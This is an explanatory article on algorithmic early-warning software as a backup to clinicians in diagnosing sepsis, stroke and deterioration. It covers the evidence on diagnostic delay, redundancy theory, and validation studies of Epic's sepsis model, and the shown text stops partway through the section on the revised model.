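# AI as a backup to clinicians in time-critical diagnosis

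## Time-critical diagnosis and how clinicians miss it

A diagnosis is time-critical if a delay of minutes or hours worsens the patient's outcome. The standard examples are sepsis, stroke and heart attack. Another is deterioration, which means a hospital patient's decline towards intensive care, cardiac arrest or death, whatever the underlying disease. Doctors and nurses make most of these diagnoses from routine information, such as a pulse, a blood test, a scan or what the patient tells them, and they are usually right. When they miss one, a treatment that would have worked earlier may be much less effective hours later.

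Hospitals have begun to use software as a backup that can catch cases clinicians miss, while clinicians continue their own checks as before. Some programs use the electronic record to recompute each patient's risk through the day. Others analyze heart tracings or brain scans, or suggest diagnoses the doctor may not have considered. Whether these programs help depends on what clinicians miss, how often and why, and research on those questions is much older than the software.

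### Why delay does harm

Sepsis is a damaging response to infection in which organs begin to fail. In its worst form, septic shock, blood pressure collapses. The best-known figure on delayed treatment comes from Kumar's 2006 retrospective study of 2,154 patients with septic shock. Survival fell by an average of 7.6% for every hour without antibiotics, according to the review *Sepsis Stewardship*.

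In newer data, the risk of death rises less steeply with delay. *Optimal timing of antibiotics administration for sepsis or septic shock* compares emergency patients by the hour of their first dose. Patients who got antibiotics between one and two hours had an 18% lower hazard of death in hospital (roughly, the death rate at any given moment) than those who waited more than three hours. For treatment within the first hour, the reduction was 15%, with a margin of error that just reached zero. So a long wait looks harmful, but these data give no sign that treatment in the first hour is better than treatment in the second.

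International guidance has moved the same way. The Society of Critical Care Medicine's *Surviving Sepsis Campaign Adult Guidelines* (2026) still recommend antibiotics ideally within an hour for shock or probable sepsis. If sepsis is only possible and the patient is not in shock, they allow up to three hours, with rapid investigation first. The panel rated the certainty of evidence for all of these time limits as very low, which is unsurprising because it would be unethical to randomise patients to delayed treatment.

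In most strokes a clot blocks an artery in the brain, and in a heart attack an artery of the heart is blocked. Tissue beyond the blockage keeps dying until blood returns, and the main treatments can only save what is still alive. This mechanism is well established, but the harm from a missed diagnosis is harder to quantify. In *Potential Diagnostic Error for Emergency Conditions, Mortality, and Healthy Days at Home*, Lin, Burke and colleagues (2025) studied 302,837 emergency admissions of older Americans for ten dangerous conditions and identified patients whom an emergency department had seen and sent home in the previous nine days. After adjustment, 15.7% of those patients died within 30 days of admission, compared with 14.9% of the rest. These figures combine all ten conditions, but patients who had been sent home also had higher mortality when heart attack and clot-type stroke were each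 analysed separately.

The gap is small, and it probably understates the harm. Among patients with bleeding inside the brain, those whom doctors had first sent home died less often, 31.5% against 37.5%. The likely reason is selection rather than any benefit from a missed diagnosis. People with small bleeds look well enough to go home, and people who die at home never enter a study of hospital admissions. The same selection presumably hides some of the harm in stroke and heart attack.

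*Association between intensive care unit transfer delay and hospital mortality* (2016) covers ward patients at five hospitals who were transferred to intensive care. The researchers measured delay from when eCART, a risk score calculated from the patient's record, first reached a critical level. Of patients who waited more than six hours for transfer, 33.2% died, compared with 24.5% of those transferred sooner, and each extra hour was associated with 3% higher odds of death. A pooled analysis, *Delayed Admission to the Intensive Care Unit and Mortality*, reports 61% higher odds of death after delay, but its component studies define delay so differently that the direction of the association is more reliable than its size.

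### Three kinds of miss

Clinicians sometimes miss a warning sign because nobody measures it. For example, a 70-year-old man on a surgical ward, two days after a bowel operation, might take 16 breaths a minute at ten in the evening and 24 by two in the morning. Counting them would take a minute, but the only nurse nearby is busy with another patient. Four hours later, staff on the morning round find him grey and confused.

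Clinicians sometimes notice the warning signs but misinterpret them. ACEP Now (2023), the newspaper of the American College of Emergency Physicians, describes a Canadian patient who came in with chest pain and a raised level of troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases. The emergency doctors referred the patient to cardiology, which was reasonable given those two findings. But the patient had an aortic dissection, a tear in the wall of the body's main artery, and died of it.

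Clinicians can also identify the disease correctly but misjudge its severity. *Unexpected intensive care transfer of admitted patients with severe sepsis* covers 358 patients whom emergency staff sent to ordinary wards. Of those who soon needed intensive care, 25% died, compared with 8% of the others. None of them had been in shock on admission, which makes the misjudgement understandable.

Sometimes a clinician reads the signs correctly but help comes late. A nurse recognises sepsis at midnight and pages the doctor on call, who is at a cardiac arrest two floors away. The doctor arrives at half past one, agrees, and asks for an intensive care bed, but none is available until morning.

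Most studies of delay don't separate these failures. *Association between ICU transfer delay and hospital mortality*, an abstract of the five-hospital study, reports a median of 5.4 hours between a patient's first critical score and the transfer. That delay includes both the time before anyone recognised the danger and the time spent waiting for a bed that staff had already requested. A warning can shorten only the first.

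### How often emergency departments get it wrong

*Diagnostic errors in the emergency department* (Newman-Toker, Peterson and colleagues, 2022), a review of 279 studies for the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), provides the most quoted estimate. It found diagnostic errors in an estimated 5.7% of emergency visits, serious harm from those errors in 0.3%, and death in 0.2%. Across 130 million US emergency visits a year, that comes to 7.4 million errors and about 250,000 deaths.

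Ten emergency medicine organisations signed a letter of protest, mainly objecting that the overall rates rest on three studies in Spain, Switzerland and Canada, with 1,758 patients in total. ACEP Now's *An Incorrect Report on Emergency Department Diagnostic Errors* (2023) reviews all three. The Spanish researchers followed 500 patients in Tenerife, and chose half of them because they had come back within 72 hours. Trainees and doctors from outside emergency medicine saw nearly 90% of the patients, and only 2% had a CT scan. The Swiss researchers found a changed diagnosis in 12.3% of admitted patients, but wrote that they were studying discrepancies, not errors. In Canada, one patient out of 503 died after a misdiagnosis, the aortic dissection described above, and the 0.2% comes from that death. ACEP Now calculates that a true 95% confidence interval around a single death would run from 6,500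 to 1.4 million deaths a year.

According to Freeman, in *ED Physicians Dispute Claims of High Diagnostic Error Rates*, the AHRQ reviewers replied that their death rate implies misdiagnosis in 6.7% of deaths associated with emergency care, which is within the 5.2% to 13% range found in autopsy studies. This comparison is a weak check because hospitals choose which deaths go to autopsy. The critics have the stronger argument about the death rate, since one event is not enough to support a national estimate. They have also shown that the 5.7% error rate is poorly founded, but not that it is too high.

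Some later figures are higher. *Diagnostic Discrepancies Between Emergency Department Assessment and Internal Medicine Discharge Diagnosis* (Ackfeld, Guechi and colleagues, 2026) followed 515 patients admitted to medical wards from a Swiss emergency department. The first diagnosis was wrong, missed or late in 10.1%, excluding conditions that nobody could reasonably have identified on arrival. *Diagnoses supported by a computerised diagnostic decision support system versus conventional diagnoses* (Hautz, Marcin and colleagues, 2025) studied 1,204 Swiss emergency patients with vague complaints such as fainting or abdominal pain. Within two weeks, 18% had died, received a changed diagnosis or unscheduled care, or moved unexpectedly to intensive care. Senior doctors who read 100 of the records in full found a missed opportunity in 54% of those with one of these events and 4% of those without,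 which implies a rate of roughly 13% for the whole group.

Lin and colleagues report a lower figure, partly because they measured something different. They started with patients known to have a dangerous condition and found that 4.5% had visited an emergency department and been sent home in the previous nine days. Some of those visits were unrelated to the later illness, so the researchers subtracted the rate at which similar people visit emergency departments anyway. That left 3.2% overall, with 2.1% for bleeding inside the brain, 10.9% for meningitis and 15.6% for spinal abscess. This is the largest American estimate here and the least open to the objections against the AHRQ review. But it excludes visits on the day of admission or the day before, so it misses the delays at issue in time-critical diagnosis, such as a stroke that doctors recognised six hours late.

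Newman-Toker and colleagues' rates for single diseases are more reliable than their totals because most come from American studies. Emergency departments missed about 1.5% of heart attacks and 17% of strokes. They missed 4% of strokes that caused weakness and 40% of those that caused dizziness. The disease is the same in both groups, so the difference must come largely from how readily the symptom suggests a stroke. This suggests that misreading symptoms is the main failure in emergency departments.

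### Staffing and deaths

On the wards, failing to notice a problem is a bigger worry, and nurses do most of the noticing. *The association between multi-disciplinary staffing levels and mortality in acute hospitals*, a systematic review, reports that having more registered nurses was associated with significantly fewer deaths in seven of twelve studies. The effects were mostly small. In one study, an extra nurse-hour per patient per day lowered the odds of death by less than 1%. In another, the odds were 10% lower in the best-staffed group than in the worst. The exception was a study in intensive care, where the risk of death with more than 2.5 patients per nurse was 3.5 times the risk with fewer than one.

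One weakness of comparing hospitals is that those with more nurses often have more of everything else. Rubbo, Saville and colleagues (2023), in *Staffing levels and hospital mortality in England*, therefore examined several staff groups together across 138 National Health Service trusts, and warned that studies of nurses alone may overstate the nurses' effect. Griffiths, Saville and colleagues (2024), in *Nursing Team Composition and Mortality Following Acute Hospital Admission*, addressed the same weakness by following individual patients from day to day, across 626,313 admissions at four centres. Patients who had spent days on short-staffed wards were more likely to die, and filling the gaps with temporary staff removed only part of the extra risk. Temporary nurses can count breaths as well as permanent ones, so the number of nurses is probably not the only factor, and knowing the ward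 and whom to call may also matter.

This evidence is not randomised, and it does not distinguish between deaths in which nobody noticed the signs and those in which a call for help went unanswered. It is still enough to show that today's disputes over staffing and software concern patient safety as well as budgets.

### Scores and teams

Hospitals had backups for clinicians before they had machine learning. In the United Kingdom, the usual one is the National Early Warning Score (NEWS), now in its second version, NEWS2. A nurse measures breathing rate, oxygen level, blood pressure, pulse, temperature and alertness. Each measurement adds more points the further it is from normal, and needing extra oxygen also adds points. The total ranges from 0 to 20, and a patient who scores 7 or more should get an urgent review by a senior clinician. A junior nurse can also cite the score to a doctor who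 might otherwise dismiss a concern.

Watson, Boulitsakis Logothetis and colleagues (2024), in *Performance of machine learning versus the national early warning score*, cite reports that deaths from sepsis and acute illness have fallen by 20%, and cardiac arrests by 50%, since hospitals adopted early warning scores. These figures are encouraging, but before-and-after reports cannot separate the effect of the scores from that of everything else that changed in those years.

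A score helps only if someone responds to it. Rapid response teams exist for this reason. They are critical-care staff whom a ward can call when a patient is getting worse. In many hospitals, any nurse may call the team without first finding the patient's own doctor, either because the patient meets fixed criteria or simply because the nurse is worried. The team examines the patient, starts treatment and arranges a transfer if needed. For sepsis, SCCM similarly suggests a bedside huddle after a positive screen, based on low-certainty evidence.

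NEWS helps when nobody has noticed that a patient is deteriorating, and the team helps when a call for help goes unanswered, but neither does much when a clinician misreads the findings. NEWS also depends on someone taking the measurements, so the man on the surgical ward gets no new score on a night when nobody counts his breaths.

### How an algorithmic monitor works

An algorithmic early warning system does the arithmetic automatically and uses more of the patient's record. The sequence is much the same across products.

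1. The program collects data from the electronic record: vital signs, blood results, age, past illnesses and, in some systems, the text of clinical notes.
2. A statistical model, which its developers have fitted to past patients with known outcomes, turns the data into a score, for example an 8% risk of death or intensive care within 24 hours. The program recalculates it at set intervals or whenever a new value arrives.
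3. The program compares the score with a threshold. A low threshold catches more patients and raises more false alarms. Watson and colleagues declined to recommend one, because the choice takes clinical, operational and ethical judgement.
4. When the score crosses the threshold, the program issues a warning, perhaps a banner in the record or a message to a phone.
5. A recipient gets the warning: the bedside nurse, the ward doctor, the rapid response team, or a nurse elsewhere who screens warnings first. That person then goes to the patient, or does not.

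The data is often the weak point. If nobody has counted the patient's breaths since ten o'clock, the program recalculates the risk from the ten o'clock value, and the score barely changes.

Three measures describe how well such a system performs. The table follows ten invented patients through one day.

| Patient | Deteriorated? | Warning | Staff recognised it | Lead time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
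| A | Yes | 02:00 | 05:00 | 3 hours |
| B | Yes | 09:00 | 10:00 | 1 hour |
| C | Yes | 14:30 | 14:00 | None (30 minutes late) |
| D | Yes | None | 21:00 | None |
| E | No | 11:00 | – | – |
| F | No | 16:00 | – | – |
| G, H, I, J | No | None | – | – |

Sensitivity is the share of patients with the condition whom the algorithm flags. Four patients deteriorated and three of them had a warning, so sensitivity is 75%. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged patients who have the condition. Three of the five flagged patients did, so it is 60%. Real wards have far fewer deteriorating patients than four in ten, which lowers this value. Lead time is how long the warning comes before staff would have recognised the condition. Patient C counts as a success for sensitivity, although staff had recognised the problem half an hour before the warning. Lead time is the hardest of the three to measure,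 because once staff can see the warnings, nobody knows when they would have noticed the problem unaided.

Watson and colleagues measured sensitivity and positive predictive value using 174,393 emergency admissions at one English hospital. About 5% of the patients died or needed critical care within 24 hours. On the patients they held back for testing, NEWS had a sensitivity of 12% and a positive predictive value of 28%. Their best model, which also used blood results and the triage nurse's free text, reached 92% and 87%. The comparison somewhat disadvantages NEWS, because staff are meant to repeat it and the study used only the readings from arrival. It may also overstate the model's performance, because the inputs included the patient's main diagnosis, which a triage nurse may not yet know. The study did not measure lead time. The patients who reached critical care did so because somebody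 had recognised the danger, and a retrospective comparison cannot establish whether the model's warning would have come first.

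## The argument for an algorithmic backup

A model that scores well on past records may still not help patients on a ward. Five conditions must hold before it can work there as a backup.

1. Staff miss cases that were detectable at the time. This fails if the missed patients showed no sign that anyone could have measured, or if staff had recognised the danger and were waiting for a bed.
2. The algorithm flags some of those cases. This fails if it flags only patients whom staff have already recognised, however high its overall sensitivity.
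3. Someone able to help acts on the flag in time. This fails if the message reaches a nurse who cannot leave another patient, or a doctor who has learned to dismiss such messages.
4. Staff keep watching as carefully as before. This fails if a quiet screen becomes a reason not to look.
5. The harm from false alarms is smaller than the gain. This fails if needless visits, tests and antibiotics cost patients more than the extra catches are worth.

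If staff already catch every detectable case, the algorithm does not flag the cases they miss, or nobody responds to its alerts, the hospital has wasted its money but patients are about as well off as before. The software can leave patients worse off if staff become less vigilant or if false alarms pull nurses away from sicker patients.

### The arithmetic of a second check

Suppose staff miss a share u of the patients who have a condition. The algorithm flags a share c of those missed patients (its sensitivity among missed cases), and someone acts in time on a share r of those flags. The share of patients still missed is then u(1 − cr).

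Suppose staff miss 100 of 1,000 patients with sepsis (u = 10%), the algorithm flags 40 of those 100 (c = 40%), and someone acts in time on 24 of the 40 flags (r = 60%). These figures are invented but plausible, and they leave 76 patients missed. Because c and r are multiplied together, the same proportional increase in either has the same effect. Raising c from 40% to 60% would rescue 36 patients instead of 24, and so would raising r from 60% to 90%.

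Now suppose staff rely on the algorithm and miss more patients themselves. The gain disappears if their own miss rate rises from u to u/(1 − cr), because multiplying that rate by (1 − cr) gives u again. Here the threshold is 10% divided by 0.76, or about 13.2%. So if staff's own misses rise from 100 to about 132, the hospital misses as many patients as it did without the algorithm.

A small change in what staff do is enough to increase their misses by a third. They used to recognise 900 of the 1,000 patients and now recognise 868, a fall of less than 4%. When clinicians are usually right, a backup has few misses to catch, while any relaxation applies to all the patients they would otherwise have recognised.

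The break-even figure assumes that the algorithm catches the extra misses at the same rate as the old ones, but the actual rate could be higher or lower. If staff become less careful only with patients the algorithm has not flagged, it catches none of the extra misses, and 24 of them are enough to cancel the gain. If staff become less careful with obvious cases, of which the algorithm flags 80%, it takes about 46 extra misses to cancel the gain.

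The formula also treats a delay of twenty minutes and a delay of six hours as the same miss. It understates the benefit by leaving out patients whom staff would have recognised eventually but whom a warning brings to their attention sooner. It leaves out false alarms, which do direct harm and also lower r through alert fatigue. If r fell to 30%, the algorithm would rescue only 12 patients, and that benefit would be cancelled if staff's own misses rose to only about 114.

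### Why the two checks fail together

Developers usually report an algorithm's sensitivity among all patients with a condition, which can overstate c. Suppose staff miss 100 of 1,000 sepsis patients, and an algorithm flags 70% of the 1,000. If the algorithm's failures were independent of staff's failures, it would flag 70 of the 100 missed patients, and with r at 60%, 58 would remain missed. But an algorithm that flags 660 of the 900 patients whom staff recognise, and only 40 of the 100 they miss, also has a sensitivity of 70%. With the same r, 76 patients would remain missed.

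The optimistic version of the argument uses a calculation from engineering. Farnam Street's web primer *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)* gives Jonathan Bendor's example of a car with two brake circuits. If each circuit fails one time in ten, independently of the other, both fail together one time in a hundred.

*When Failure is an Option* (Downer, 2009) describes what happens when backups do not fail independently. In 1982 a British Airways 747 lost all four engines over the Indian Ocean because they had all taken in ash from the same volcano. The industry had thought a four-engine failure so unlikely that it taught pilots to treat signs of one as an instrument fault. In 1996 the guidance computer of the Ariane 5 rocket received a number too large to handle, shut down and passed control to an identical backup, which shut down for the same reason a few milliseconds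 later.

On a ward, the nurse and the algorithm both depend on measurements that someone has taken and charted, so a missing measurement handicaps both. Even a complete chart may contain no warning. Tóth, Meytlis and colleagues (2020), in *Let Sleeping Patients Lie*, trained a neural network on records from a large American hospital group to predict at 10 p.m. which patients would stay stable overnight. It used vital signs, age and the Modified Early Warning Score (MEWS), which works much like NEWS. In the test data it wrongly classed 132 patient-nights as stable. The researchers reviewed the three days before each of those nights and found that the readings had been largely flat, then worsened abruptly during the night, so a nurse reading the same chart at 10 p.m. would have had no warning either.

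A model can also inherit a clinician's mistake if it uses the clinician's diagnosis as an input, as the English triage model did. If a triage nurse enters "indigestion" for a heart attack, that error becomes an input to the model that is supposed to catch it.

The software is most independent of clinicians, and most useful as a backup, when the signs are in the record but nobody has put them together. For example, a nurse might chart a breathing rate of 24 and be called away, and a blood result might come back an hour later, after the doctor who ordered it has gone off shift. The software recalculates the risk regardless of who is on duty or how tired they are.

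Engineers try to make two checks more independent by giving them different inputs. Some aircraft, for example, measure altitude by air pressure, radar and satellite. Tóth and colleagues suggest something similar for sleeping patients. By their calculation, a heart monitor set to alarm at 110 beats a minute would have identified 113 of the 132 patients whom the network misclassified. At 100 beats it would have identified 93% of them, but would also have woken 7% of the patients who really were stable. They did not try the alarm on a ward. Downer cites experiments in which backups of different design were safer than identical ones, but less safe than fully independent ones would have been.

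### Layers of defence

The standard picture of backups in medicine comes from the psychologist James Reason, whose paper *Human error* (2000) compares an organisation's defences to slices of Swiss cheese. Every layer has holes, which open, close and move about, and a patient usually comes to harm only when the holes in several layers line up. Reason gives two causes for the holes. Active failures are the slips and mistakes of people in direct contact with the patient, and their effects are usually short-lived. Latent conditions, such as understaffing, time pressure and untrustworthy alarms, come from earlier decisions by designers and managers and may lie dormant for years.

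An algorithmic monitor adds another slice, but latent conditions can open holes in several slices at once. *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents* describes the holes as opening and closing at random, which would make several layers very safe, but Reason writes that mishaps are far from random and tend to fall into recurrent patterns. A staffing decision that leaves a ward two nurses short at night can open a hole in three layers, because nobody counts the breaths, the program works from old values, and whoever receives a warning is busy with someone else. The shortage also means that r is probably lowest during the hours when staff miss most, so a hospital that measures r over a whole week is likely to overestimate what the backup does on a bad night.

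*Hot cheese*, which proposes a different model, reports another complaint, that Reason's picture is too simple and static. This is a serious problem for a backup because a nurse may work differently once one is added, whereas a slice of cheese stays the same when another is placed behind it.

### Sagan's objection

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, experts urged Congress to put more guards at American nuclear plants. The political scientist Scott Sagan (2004) warned in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* that more guards could produce less security. Farnam Street's extracts from his article give three ways this can happen.

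Adding a backup can introduce a common-mode error, a fault in one component that disables all of them. Downer illustrates this with aircraft engines. Suppose each engine fails on one flight in ten, one failure in ten is an explosion that destroys the aircraft, and the aircraft can fly on a single engine. The chance of disaster is about 2.8% per flight with two engines and about 3.9% with four, because the added risk of an explosion outweighs the reduced risk of losing all power. The closest equivalent on a ward is a false alarm that sends the rapid response team to the wrong bed while another patient collapses.

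Sagan's next mechanism is social shirking, in which people do less because they expect others to do the work. He points out that engineers could ignore this because machine parts are unaware of one another, whereas people know when they have a backup. *Redundancy and Reliability*, a short economic model of the same effect, finds that adding redundancy can make a system less reliable because of free-riding, even if cost is not a constraint.

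The last is overcompensation, using the extra safety to take more risk. Sagan's main case is the space shuttle Challenger. On the night before the launch in January 1986, engineers worried that cold would stop a rubber seal in the booster from closing properly. All four senior managers at the manufacturer first supported a delay, but changed their minds when an official reminded them that there was a second seal behind it. The cold stiffened both seals. Others attribute the decision to pressure to launch or a gradual acceptance of known faults, so the case supports Sagan's argument less clearly than he suggests. A hospital would overcompensate if it gave each nurse more patients because the ward now had a monitor.

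The replies to Sagan mostly accept his mechanisms but dispute how large their effects are. Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, shows that Sagan's result depends heavily on one assumption. Sagan assumed that a lone guard is 75% effective and that each additional guard lowers everyone's effectiveness by 15 percentage points, so a force of six is useless. If each new guard instead multiplies everyone's effectiveness by 0.85, the force becomes considerably more effective than Sagan's ever was and never collapses. Bunn thinks the second version is more plausible because people with long experience of guarding such places use large forces.

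Even on Sagan's own figures, the second guard is worth having. One guard alone is 75% effective, while two guards who are each 60% effective, and otherwise fail independently, are 84% effective together. The second guard stops 60% of what the first lets through. In the sepsis example, however, the algorithm and the people who respond to it rescue only 24% of the cases staff miss, so far less shirking would cancel out the benefit.

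Bunn also points out that a backup can make people try harder. Some guards at American plants said they would probably run from an attack because they felt hopelessly outgunned, and reinforcements might persuade them to stay and fight. Similarly, a junior nurse who sees a high score on the screen might be more willing to wake a consultant.

In *Redundancy in Designs*, Yellman (2006) argues that Sagan overstated the pitfalls of redundancy, and separates failures that share an outside cause from failures in which one induces the other. The two kinds need different remedies. An uncounted breathing rate is an outside cause, since the nurse and the algorithm both lack the measurement, and a bedside sensor might fix it. If a nurse stops checking the patient because the screen shows no alert, the failure is induced, and a sensor might make it worse.

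Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, modeled Sagan's three mechanisms in a computer simulation. In the simulation, common-mode errors made security fall as the guard force grew. Shirking wasted effort and made the common-mode problem worse, while overcompensation alone did not backfire. These results depend on the simulation's assumptions, and its common-mode error was terrorists infiltrating the guard force, which has no obvious counterpart on a hospital ward.

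High reliability theory is more favourable to backup. According to *It's time to step it up*, the theory draws on organisations such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control, and explains their good records partly by overlap in competence, tasks and responsibility. But when Tamuz and Harrison (2006) applied it to hospitals, they found that double-checking medicines can make staff less mindful of risk.

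Sagan has shown that a backup can do harm, but whether this one does depends on how much clinicians relax, which theory cannot determine. Bunn recommended measuring the effect in the mock attacks that American nuclear plants already had to stage. He added that guards who know they are being tested are unlikely to shirk, and the same may be true of nurses who know they are in a trial.

### Backup or replacement

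Hospitals use the same software in several ways, and only some of them leave the first check as it was.

| Arrangement | What staff do | If the software misses a patient |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Backup | Make their own check as before, and also respond to warnings | The patient depends on staff's own check, as before |
| First reader | Look at a scan or tracing after the software has marked it | Staff start from a result that looks clear |
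| Queue tool | Read every case, in an order the software sets | The patient waits longer |
| Mandatory trigger | Start set tests or treatment at every warning, unless someone overrides it | Nothing starts automatically, and staff may take that as reassurance |
| Replacement | Check only the patients whom the software selects | Nobody checks |

The queue tool can delay a diagnosis even though a person still reads every scan. Suppose each scan takes ten minutes to read, and the software fails to flag one showing a stroke while moving four others ahead of it. The radiologist then reaches it 40 minutes later than if the hospital had never bought the software. A mandatory trigger has the advantage of pushing r towards 100%, but every false alarm then leads to unnecessary tests or treatment.

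An algorithm that helps as a backup to staff can still miss too many patients to replace their checks. The algorithm that flags 70% of sepsis patients reduced the number missed from 100 to 76 when staff kept checking patients themselves. If staff stopped checking and waited for its warnings, 300 of the 1,000 patients would go unrecognised, even if staff responded perfectly to every flag.

Few hospitals would openly choose to replace checks with an algorithm, but it can happen one patient at a time. Suppose a nurse is due to check a man at 2 a.m., sees that the screen shows low risk, and lets him sleep. The algorithm has then replaced that check, whatever the hospital calls it. Without new readings, the score stays low, which gives the nurse the same reason to skip the next check.

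She may still have made a reasonable choice. Tóth and colleagues cite links between broken sleep and delirium, weakened immunity and higher mortality, and they built their network to let patients sleep. At its least cautious setting, it would spare patients the overnight checks on about half of all nights and wrongly class 2 nights in 10,000 as stable. Those errors make up about 1.3% of the nights on which a patient's MEWS reached the danger level of 7, and most of the misjudged patients only just reached it.

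Evidence from children is similar but weaker. *Recent Evidence on Factors and Potential Interventions Affecting Patient Sleep* describes 354 stable children who had undergone surgery. Overnight checks produced at least one abnormal reading in 62% of them, yet only 1.4% went to intensive care. The review concludes that routine night checks have limited value, but 58% of the children were treated as a result of the checks, usually with medication, which may partly explain why so few got worse. In another project, *Promoting a Sleep-friendly Environment by Minimizing Overnight Room Entries*, doctors hesitated to reduce overnight vital-sign checks because they feared missing early deterioration.

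Unlike the nurse, Tóth and colleagues set out to find patients who could safely go unchecked, chose a threshold for that purpose and counted the errors. Lee, Savage and colleagues (2021), in *Sleeping Safely!*, were similarly open about changing the first check. They used a children's early warning score to decide who could have a less disruptive check at 4 a.m., then reviewed the charts to see whether any of those children had needed more care. The nurse at 2 a.m. is using a score that its developers tuned to raise alarms, so "low" may mean only "below the alarm threshold". NEWS missed most of the dangerously ill patients in the English emergency data, and anyone who took the absence of a flag as reassurance would have thought those patients were safe.

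The screen's effect also depends on what the nurse would have done without it. Tóth and colleagues note that thin night staffing already makes nurses skip or delay checks, and that nurses decide by intuition whom to check less often. If a nurse has time for only eight of her twelve patients, she will miss four checks anyway, and the score may help her choose which four. The software then works more like a queue tool. But if she had time for all twelve and visited eight, the software has replaced four checks. A hospital could get some idea of which is happening by counting the vital signs nurses chart between midnight and six, before and after the screens go live.

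## Which missed cases the algorithm catches, and how many false alarms it raises

Developers usually sum up an algorithm's accuracy in a single number, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). For sepsis, this is the probability that the algorithm gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who developed sepsis than to a randomly chosen patient who did not. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect algorithm would reach 1.

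That number doesn't reflect what staff already knew. Suppose a doctor examines a feverish woman at noon, suspects sepsis, and orders antibiotics, a blood culture and a lactate test (lactate rises when tissues run short of oxygen). The algorithm uses those orders as data, and at one o'clock her score crosses the threshold. At two o'clock her test results come back, and she meets the formal definition of sepsis. An evaluator who compares the time of the warning with the time she met the definition will record a correct prediction made an hour early, even though the doctor had acted an hour before the warning.

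An algorithm whose AUROC came from detecting patients whom clinicians had already diagnosed would be almost worthless as a backup. A hospital needs to know the algorithm's sensitivity among the cases clinicians miss (c), which developers rarely report. The history of the most widely used sepsis algorithm in American hospitals shows how much an algorithm's overall performance can differ from its performance on missed cases.

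### The first Epic Sepsis Model

In 2018, Epic Systems released a sepsis model to go with its electronic record software. The model was a logistic regression, which adds up weighted items from the record and converts the total into a score from 0 to 100. Epic had developed and checked it on 405,000 patient encounters, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, but kept the details proprietary. Hundreds of hospitals were using it before outsiders had tested it adequately.

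Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of them. At a threshold of 6, the model flagged 843 of those 2,552 stays, a sensitivity of 33%, and missed the other 1,709. It flagged 6,971 stays in total, so its positive predictive value was 12%. Its AUROC was 0.63, much lower than Epic had reported.

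Of the 843 patients the model correctly flagged, clinicians were already treating 660 promptly. The other 183 had not received antibiotics in good time. Counting false alarms, the model produced about 38 warnings for each patient it might have helped. Even 183 may be too high an estimate of those patients, since some treatment is late for reasons other than a missed diagnosis.

Epic disputed the result, partly over the definition of sepsis. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers conceded that Epic's own analysis was not wrong, but said it relied on billing codes, which are too imprecise about when sepsis begins. Epic also said that a higher threshold, with fewer false positives, would suit doctors and nurses better. In a 2023 study that EHRIntelligence describes, higher thresholds reduced false alarms, but the model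 missed too many patients and its warnings came even later.

The Epic sepsis model also performed poorly outside Michigan. Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024), in *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, tested it on 145,885 visits to two county emergency departments and found a sensitivity of 14.7% and a positive predictive value of 7.6% over a six-hour window. In a comparison of nine hospitals, summarised in the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, the model performed worse where more patients had sepsis, cancer or several illnesses at once, though these hospitals have a great deal to gain from a good backup.

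### Accuracy before anyone had acted

Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, tested whether the model was following clinicians. They calculated the model's accuracy three times on 77,582 stays at the same Michigan centre, 3,766 of them with sepsis, each time discarding more of the later scores.

| Scores counted | AUROC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
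| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The whole stay | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Until the patient met the definition of sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Until the first order suggesting that staff suspected sepsis | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

In 85% of the hospital stays with sepsis, clinicians had ordered antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a lactate test or a blood culture before the patient met the definition of sepsis. When the researchers counted only the model's scores from before the first of these orders, the model did no better than guessing.

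Jenna Wiens, who led the work, suspected that some of the model's data "encodes, perhaps unintentionally, clinician suspicion" (University of Michigan, *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection may be cribbing doctors' suspicions*, 2024). The model's use of antibiotics as an input supports this, as does the effect of excluding scores after each of the four orders. Excluding those after the blood culture lowered accuracy most, to 0.53, while excluding those after fluids barely changed it. Doctors tend to order cultures when they strongly suspect infection, but they give fluids for many reasons.

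Earlier prediction is also harder for any model, because the record contains less. Kamran and colleagues built a simple comparison model from vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, but not clinicians' orders. With earlier prediction, its AUROC fell from 0.60 to 0.51, while Epic's fell from 0.62 to 0.47. By that comparison, more than half of Epic's fall came from predicting earlier, and the model's use of clinicians' decisions could explain the rest. For a hospital that wants a backup, the cause hardly matters, because the warnings were uninformative when staff most needed them.

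A stronger objection is that an order doesn't always mean the doctor suspects sepsis. Lactate was the first of the four orders in 47% of stays, and doctors may request it for other reasons, so the researchers may have ended the evaluation period too soon for some patients. When they ended it at antibiotics or fluids instead, the AUROC was 0.55, still close to guessing.

The 20% sensitivity is a rough guide to c for this model, because it covers every patient with sepsis, including those whom staff went on to recognise promptly without help. Among the patients staff would have missed, c could be higher or lower. In *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds*, an Epic spokesperson told Becker's Hospital Review that organisations using the model in other workflows had published improvements in patients' outcomes, a claim that a study of accuracy cannot confirm or refute.

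### The revised model

Epic released a second version in 2022. It uses gradient-boosted trees, which add together many small decision trees, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. Its developers trained it on Sepsis-3, a clinical definition of sepsis, and a hospital can retrain it on its own patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) write in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* that the new version addresses the earlier methodological concerns, including the use of antibiotics as a predictor. The model's inputs still include medicines and procedures, so its predictions may still partly reflect what clinicians think.

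The researchers tested the algorithm on 227,091 encounters in four American health systems. In each system, they set the threshold to give 60% sensitivity. They also measured the algorithm's accuracy before clinicians first ordered antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture.

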